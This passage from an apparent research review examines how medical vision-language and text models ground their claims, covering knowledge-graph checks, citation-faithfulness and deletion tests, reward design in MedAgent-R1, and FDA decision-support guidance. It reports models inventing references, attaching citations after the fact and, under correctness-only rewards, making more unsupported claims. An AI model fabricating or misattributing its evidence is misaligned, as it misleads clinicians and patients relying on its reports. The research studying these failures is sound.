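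Looking at the image again did not solve the problem. By the paper's definition, 35.0% of the test cases needed a second look. The model looked again in 51.6% of cases, including 64.3% of those that needed it. About 44% of its second looks were therefore necessary, compared with 35% if it had chosen cases at random. Chen and colleagues also rewarded the model for looking at a region that matched its text. This raised recall on disease labels from 30.6% to 32.4% but lowered precision from 26.1% to 18.0%, which suggests more false findings.

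### Requiring several kinds of evidence to agree

Another way to constrain a model is to let it draw a conclusion only when different kinds of evidence agree. Khan, Chhabriya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsible Multimodal Medical Reasoning via Context-Aligned Vision-Language Models*, describe their method in these terms. They use no knowledge graph. Their vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, receives:

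- the chest radiograph
- the radiologist's report
- statistics about the image's brightness and texture
- a summary of which areas influenced a separate image classifier
- medical terms found in the report

The model must then return an impression with its supporting evidence, a number for uncertainty, a note on limitations and a safety warning. The table shows the average number of hallucinated keywords per study, rather than the number of complete clinical claims that were hallucinated.

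| Information given to the model | Hallucinated keywords per study |
|---|---|
| Image only | 1.14 |
| Image and image statistics | 1.11 |
| Image and classifier summary | 1.01 |
| Image, statistics and classifier summary | 0.60 |
| Image and radiologist's report | 0.25 |
| All of these | 0.28 |

The fall from 1.14 to 0.25 reported in the paper's abstract comes from giving the model the radiologist's report, which largely contains the answer. Adding the other evidence to the report made the result slightly worse. The fall to 0.60 without the report is more interesting, since a system could achieve it before a radiologist reads the image, but it is hard to explain. The classifier summary describes how concentrated the influential areas are but doesn't name a finding, so it can't directly contradict an invented effusion. The model may have mentioned fewer findings, and Khan and colleagues don't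 report omissions.

The published procedure also has no step that compares the sources or withholds a conclusion when they disagree. Its final checks cover the output's format, overly definite wording and the safety warning. The sources aren't independent either, because the medical terms come from the radiologist's report and the statistics come from the image.

The other results provide little evidence of careful reasoning. The AUC rose from 0.918 to 0.925, but it measures a separate, simple classifier that used report and image features, and doesn't measure the vision-language model's conclusions. In a test on 50 studies, the model's stated uncertainty was always 0.70 before it received the extra evidence. Afterwards the figure varied, but the share of outputs stating any limitations fell from 100% to 80%.

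A stricter version would specify the evidence each claim needs. "Slightly larger than before" would need two dated images and a measurement on each, while "possibly from heart failure" would need the effusion, a medical link to heart failure and some comparison with other causes. Agreement between a report and a list of words taken from it would not count as evidence for either claim.

### VeriLLMed: comparing reasoning with a graph

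*VeriLLMed* (Xiang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph to show developers where a model's reasoning goes wrong. The study tested GPT-5-mini on 530 diagnostic questions from medical licensing exams, using text only. The graph, iBKH, merges 18 biomedical sources, and VeriLLMed uses its 19,236 diseases and 1,361 symptoms.

For each question, the model writes its reasoning as a chain of linked concepts. VeriLLMed matches these to the graph and finds the shortest paths from the patient's symptoms to the correct answer. A language model removes paths that don't fit the case, and the rest serve as the reference. The program then looks for three kinds of error:

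- **Missing error:** the model leaves out a concept from the reference that leads to the correct diagnosis but not to the model's answer.
- **Relation error:** the model links two concepts that no path in the graph connects.
- **Branch error:** the model moves from a concept that can lead to the correct diagnosis to one that can't.

The display groups similar errors across questions. One developer saw that the model often neglected fever when the answer was a noninfectious disease, and tended to diagnose an infection instead. He added a few worked examples of these cases to the prompt. The model then correctly answered all eight questions where it had made this error, and accuracy rose from 81.5% to 84.3%. A second developer found that the model too often treated itching as a sign of skin disease. Adding examples of itching caused by other diseases raised accuracy to 85.5%.

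These gains are about 15 and 21 more correct answers. Since only eight questions had the fever error, about half of the first gain must have come from other questions. Xiang and colleagues did not repeat the runs or try unrelated examples, and they say these were not controlled tests. The display may have helped the developers find real weaknesses, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

VeriLLMed needs the correct diagnosis to build its reference, so it can't check a report on a new patient. It also tests whether concepts are connected, not how strongly one supports another. The program can follow links between diseases and symptoms in both directions. Taken literally, this allows a path from fever to pneumonia to breathlessness to heart failure. If a model ignored the fever in the emergency department example and diagnosed heart failure, the program would not flag the fever as missing,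 because the path connects fever to both diseases. VeriLLMed did flag missing fever in the exam questions, so gaps in the graph or an unstated limit on path length may block such paths in practice. VeriLLMed would still lack the base rates that the diagnosis depends on.

### Reports written from fixed fields

A model could avoid the difficulty of turning prose into triples by filling in a form instead, with fields for each finding's presence, side, size and certainty, and for the date of the comparison scan. Each field could link to its own evidence.

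Fixed fields could completely prevent one kind of unsupported claim, because the software could disable the comparison field when the hospital's archive contained no earlier scan. But the form would have to exclude free text. The reports that Kang and colleagues studied already grouped findings under fixed organ headings, and the models still invented comparisons in the text under those headings. Fixed fields also don't ensure that an entry is true, because a model can select "small left effusion" from a menu as easily as it can write the words.

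Moving existing reports into forms seems to cause more omissions than inventions. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026), a language model transferred radiologists' free text into templates. Doctors in training found unsupported content in 5 of 513 radiography reports (1.0%) and 6 of 407 CT reports (1.5%). Among the 50 reports of each type that scored lowest for similarity, incomplete transcription was the main error in 31 radiography reports and 32 CT reports, while invented content was the main error in 1 and 3. The model worked from text, so these rates don't show how well a vision-language model would fill in a form from an image.

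A form would leave out some of what the radiologist wants to tell clinicians. One reference report in Li and colleagues' paper recommends a contrast CT scan for a suspicious mass, and another records that the radiologist paged a colleague about free air. A form based on the fourteen CheXpert labels has no place for either. Designers can add fields for recommendations and urgent calls, but they can't anticipate every unusual finding, and a longer form takes more time to complete and read.

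The argument is the hardest thing to put in a field. A form might record "heart failure: possible" and "pneumonia: possible", which loses the same information as the triples did. It could add a probability for each, but radiologists would then have to give precise numbers for judgements they now express in words. A mixed report would avoid some of this loss. The model would fill in the presence, side, size and comparison date, which software can check against the image and the archive. A radiologist would write the sentence about heart failure and pneumonia.

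## What tracing a claim to its source shows

Each field in a form, or each sentence in a report, could carry a link to its evidence. But a working link doesn't show that the claim is sound. Suppose a model writes that an effusion suggests heart failure and cites a triple from a cardiology guideline. Calling this claim traceable could mean any of four things:

1. The claim names a source.
2. The source exists and has a date.
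3. The source supports the claim.
4. The source caused the model to make the claim.

A model can name a source for anything it writes, and even a real source may have nothing to do with the claim. A source can also support a claim without having caused the model to make it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) gives the example of a model that recalls a drug interaction from its training and then cites a document that happens to confirm it.

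A source can also influence a claim without supporting it. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen. The model probably took the figure from the study it cited, which had used that dose but had not examined which doses are safe.

### What a graph adds to a citation

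| Property | Passages of text | Graph facts |
|---|---|---|
| The claim names a source | A citation points to a passage, which may contain many facts | A citation can point to a single triple |
| The source exists and has a date | The document usually carries its own title and date | The graph has these only if its builders stored them |
| The source supports the claim | A passage keeps conditions and exceptions but takes longer to read | A triple is quick to compare with the claim but may omit conditions |
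| The source caused the claim | Overlapping passages make it hard to isolate one fact | Researchers can delete one fact and leave the rest |

A graph's main advantage is that a reader knows exactly which fact a citation refers to, and a researcher can remove that fact alone. This depends on how the system uses the graph. For example, HalluciGuard-Eye blends all the retrieved triples into one vector, so there is no specific triple to cite for any sentence it generates.

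A graph is often worse than its source text for dates and support. It is probably best to link each triple to its original passage, as in Hu and colleagues' diabetes system. Even then, a general source covers only half of the example claim, because the reader still needs the image to check for the effusion.

### Eighteen experts check passages and citations

In a Yale-led study, Kim and colleagues measured how often retrieved passages and citations contain what an answer needs. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered 200 text questions with and without retrieval. The tests used no images or knowledge graph. Half the questions came from real patients, and half were in the style of US medical licensing exams. With retrieval, the models received 16 passages per question from research articles, textbooks, guidelines and Wikipedia.

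Eighteen medical experts made 80,482 annotations. Nine medical students checked the passages and citations against 1,924 facts that the answers needed. Nine residents and fellows judged the answers without knowing which model had written them or whether it had used retrieval.

Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages contained any part of a needed fact. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages did.

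| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages, as a share of the retrieved passages cited | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| Cited passages, as a share of the relevant passages retrieved | 48.5% | 27.4% |
| References that matched no retrieved passage | 11.1% | 34.5% |
| Answers without a factual error, no retrieval | 68.0% | 39.5% |
| Answers without a factual error, with retrieval | 62.0% | 38.5% |

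GPT-4o's six-point fall amounts to 12 answers, so it could be due to chance. The experts also agreed only moderately about what was factual. Even so, there is no sign that retrieval made the answers more accurate.

The models also invented references. The researchers looked up a sample of the references that matched no retrieved passage. They could not confirm that 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's existed. If the sample is typical, these make up about 1.5% of all GPT-4o's references and 27% of all Llama's. Software could block such references by rejecting any that match no retrieved passage. A graph allows the same check but has no advantage here.

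The 41.3% isn't the share of statements supported by their citations, because a passage could support a statement in the answer and still count as irrelevant if the fact wasn't on the list. Even so, GPT-4o's statements were factual almost as often when it cited an irrelevant passage (95.2%) as when it cited a relevant one (97.1%), so a reader who checked only whether the statements were true would miss nearly all of the poor citations.

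Retrieval also seemed to make the models leave out facts they knew. Of the needed facts that no passage contained, Llama covered 46.7% without retrieval and 39.4% with it. GPT-4o's coverage fell less, from 58.1% to 56.4%. An incomplete graph could have the same effect, though Kim and colleagues did not test one.

### Better retrieval and stronger models

Kim and colleagues then made two changes. The model first answered without retrieval, and the system used the model's reasoning as the search query. A filter trained on the experts' judgements removed passages that looked irrelevant. On 2,374 exam-style questions, this pipeline beat ordinary retrieval for all nine models tested. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no retrieval.

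| Model | Ordinary retrieval | Improved retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.1 | +6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.7 | +2.6 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 |

Neither ordinary nor improved retrieval helped the two strongest models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B. On 1,278 published clinical cases, ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 5.0 points and improved retrieval lowered it by 1.0 point. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models already contain most of the information in the retrieved passages, while irrelevant passages can still cause errors.

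The same reasoning probably applies to graphs. Current models are stronger than GPT-5.4, so a triple stating that heart failure can cause an effusion is unlikely to add information they lack. A graph is more useful if it holds recent guidelines, a hospital's own rules or the patient's record.

Citations could still help readers check an answer when retrieval doesn't improve it, but in 27 cases that experts checked in detail, 36.3% of the passages that Llama-3.1-8B cited in the improved pipeline were irrelevant. Searching with the model's first answer can also reinforce a mistake. In one case, the model first suspected that a child had a parvovirus infection, so the search returned passages about that infection and missed the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis. CliQ-RRG has the same weakness when it searches its graph with a draft report.

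### MedAgent-R1: rewarding citations that support the claim

*MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) measured the support for each claim. Its text model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, searches guidelines and drug information, PubMed abstracts, and a knowledge graph built from UMLS and the drug database DrugBank. The model then writes a list of claims with citations, followed by an answer.

The paper's "fabrication rate" is the share of claims that have no citation or whose own citations don't support them. GPT-5.5 judged this on 800 questions, and physicians who checked its judgements largely agreed (kappa 0.82). A true claim with the wrong citation also counts, so the rate measures citation quality rather than how often the model makes things up.

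| Version | Accuracy | Claims without a supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by imitation | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Then rewarded for correct answers only | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Then rewarded for correct answers and supported claims | 75.1% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o with the same search tools | 84.3% | 8.8% |

Rewarding only correct answers made the model more accurate but nearly doubled the share of claims without a supporting citation. The full reward prevents this with a gate:

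*R* = correct × gate + *a* × support + *b* × relevance − *c* × searches

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The gate is 1 only if every claim has at least one citation that a separate program scores above a threshold for support, so a single poorly cited claim cancels the credit for a right answer. "Support" is the average score, or a penalty if any claim fails. The other terms reward relevant search results and discourage the model from collecting many citations just to raise the chance that one fits. When only the gate was removed from the reward, 12.8% of claims lacked a supporting citation.

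All versions used the same three sources, so the results don't show what the graph contributed. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the reward can make claims agree with their citations but can't ensure the cited evidence influenced the answer.

### Citations attached after the answer

A model may settle on an answer first and then attach whichever source seems to fit. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for this with general questions and retrieved passages. Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B, without further training. The test has three steps:

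1. The model answers a question from five passages and ends each sentence with one citation.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from one of its sentences into a passage that the sentence did not cite.
3. The model answers again, and they check whether the citation has moved to the altered passage.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, even though the Ledger article was still available.

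The model might have cited the altered passage anyway, so the test needs a control without the added words:

effect = P(cites the passage | words added) − P(cites the passage | no words added)

The table shows how much the control matters, using questions from Natural Questions, a public set based on Wikipedia.

| Where the words went | Cited with the words | Cited without them | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
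| A retrieved passage that the answer had not cited | 14.0% | 0% | +14.0 points |
| A passage brought in from another question | 10.8% | 0% | +10.8 points |
| A passage that the answer already cited for another sentence | 84.1% | 100% | −15.9 points |

Without the control, the last row would make the evidence of unfaithful citation look much stronger than it is, because the researchers chose passages that the model already cited and the row counts a citation anywhere in the answer.

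For the main test (first row), the effect was 14.8 points on a second Wikipedia-based set and 9.1 points on a third. Khan and Bhuyan summarise this as about one unfaithful citation in seven, but pooling the three sets gives 12.9%, which is closer to one in eight. The rate was only 2.9% on a set based on other web pages, so it depends heavily on the material.

These rates may overcount or undercount unfaithful citations. A model that cites the altered passage once it contains the words might simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages, and Khan and Bhuyan have not checked by hand how often this explanation applies. The test can also miss unfaithful citations, because a model that answers from memory might still choose its citation by meaning and ignore four stray words.

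Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was slightly worse on the web pages. MedAgent-R1's citations got much worse with this kind of reward, but that study measured whether citations supported the claims, and its model chose its own searches.

Van Dort and Heuss studied what inside Llama-3.1-8B causes it to cite a document. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, and gave it either a document that contained the answer or an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run to the other and measured how much this changed its tendency to start a citation. That tendency depended heavily on whether the document and the question mentioned the same entity. The internal state at the point where the model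 gave its answer was not among the strongest influences.

If larger models also cite by matching names, they could find graphs particularly difficult to cite correctly. A search for "pleural effusion" returns many triples containing that entity, so matching names would do little to help the model choose the one that supports its claim. But the experiment used a small model and single-fact questions, and nobody seems to have repeated it with triples.

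### The deletion test

Removing the cited fact and seeing whether the claim changes tests causation more directly. In the effusion example, researchers would run the model once with the heart failure triple, once without it, and a third time with it restored but an uncited triple of similar length removed. The third run tests whether other changes to the prompt have the same effect.

| When the cited triple is missing | Likely explanation |
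|---|---|
| The claim disappears, but removing the uncited triple has no effect | The model needed the cited triple |
| The claim disappears, as it does without the uncited triple | The model's output is unstable |
| The claim remains and cites another triple | The other triple was enough, or the model cites whatever is available |
| The claim remains without a citation | The model relied on its training or on the image |

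Most models choose their words partly at random, so researchers need to repeat each run. If the claim appears in 18 of 20 reports with the triple and 5 of 20 without it, the triple raises its frequency by 65 percentage points. Graphs also often support the same conclusion in several ways. If either of two triples is enough to produce the claim, removing only one changes nothing, so researchers may need to remove both together.

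MM-KG passed a version of this test, because deleting the decisive relation removed the whole benefit of its graph facts. But a fact can cause a claim and still be wrong, and MM-KG's model relied as much on contraindications that doctors routinely ignored as on those they followed.

Chen and colleagues ran a cruder version of this test on MedAgent-R1, replacing all retrieved material with irrelevant content. Accuracy fell by 17 points for the full system and 5 points for the version rewarded only for correct answers. They conclude that the second version mostly answered from memory. Some of the 17-point drop may have occurred because the irrelevant content misled the model, rather than because useful evidence was missing. A run with no retrieved material would separate the two effects. The result also suggests that bad sources do more damage when a model is trained to depend on its sources.

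For a model that reads images, a full test would cover both the finding and the diagnosis. Blacking out the effusion in the image, as CoEV does, should remove the finding and the diagnosis based on it. Deleting the triple should remove "suggesting heart failure" but leave the effusion in the report. Researchers have altered larger parts of the graphs behind HalluciGuard-Eye, PathKGen and GraphRAG-Rad, but those experiments don't show which fact led to which sentence. The deletion test would work even for systems that convert triples to vectors, because it requires only a list of the input facts.

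### No evidence yet that citations help clinicians catch errors

No published study seems to show clinicians using a graph path or a citation to catch an error in a model's report. The ophthalmologists who worked with HalluciGuard-Eye made fewer serious errors, but no group saw its output without the graph paths. The people who used VeriLLMed to find faults were developers who already had the correct diagnoses.

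Citations could make errors harder to catch. Van Dort and Heuss cite research in which even misleading explanations increased people's trust in AI output. If a model reports an effusion on a normal radiograph, a genuine knowledge-graph path from effusion to heart failure might make the report more convincing, but a reader could find the mistake only by checking the image.

A useful trial would give radiologists draft reports with known errors. One group would see no sources, a second would see the correct graph path and the relevant part of the image, and a third would see a real path that doesn't support the claim. The researchers would measure how many errors each group caught, how many true statements it wrongly deleted and how long it took. The third group's results would show whether radiologists read the sources or were merely reassured by them.

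### What the US regulator asks

US law treats some software that supports clinical decisions as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The agency's current interpretation is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it published on January 6 and reissued on January 29. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software is exempt only if it meets four criteria:

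1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or certain other signals.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

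A vision-language model that drafts a report from a radiograph fails the first criterion. However good its citations are, they can't make it exempt.

*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a set of FDA slides on the new guidance, gives the example of software that summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a specific diagnosis based on guidelines. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for this software if only one option is clinically appropriate and a professional finalises the text. The software remains a regulated device if it also analyses the image to produce the findings, or if it bases the diagnosis on information that nobody can verify as coming from well-understood and accepted sources. A text-only tool that relied on an unchecked graph might therefore lose its exemption, although the guidance doesn't mention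 knowledge graphs.

The fourth criterion deals most directly with traceability. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe:

- its purpose, intended users and patients
- the information it needs about the patient
- how it works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in clinical studies
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data

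The FDA also wants users to be able to identify the sources, for example by a guideline's date or version. This covers the first two meanings of traceability. For support, the FDA suggests showing how the patient's data match the guideline's criteria, which a citation alone does not do.

The guidance comes closest to addressing what influenced an output in its example of software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. That software fails the fourth criterion partly because doctors can't see which key variables influenced its recommendations. But the FDA doesn't ask developers to prove, by a deletion test or any other method, that a cited source influenced the output. The guidance is also non-binding, and developers can use other approaches if professionals can still review the basis of the advice.

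In this guidance, the FDA advises developers to put the most important information first and avoid overload, so a long list of retrieved triples would be a poor explanation. The FDA also considers that software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because professionals are unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. The agency is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion.

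The four criteria determine which software is exempt. They don't set out what a device that reads images must show about its sources, and the FDA is still working out its approach to generative AI. In June 2026, Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) covered the agency's decision on First Read, a tool from the company Aidoc that analyses chest radiographs and drafts report text. The designation is not a clearance to market the tool. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices and asked for views on assessing risk, evaluating devices before sale and monitoring them afterwards. Patients, providers and companies sent hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*
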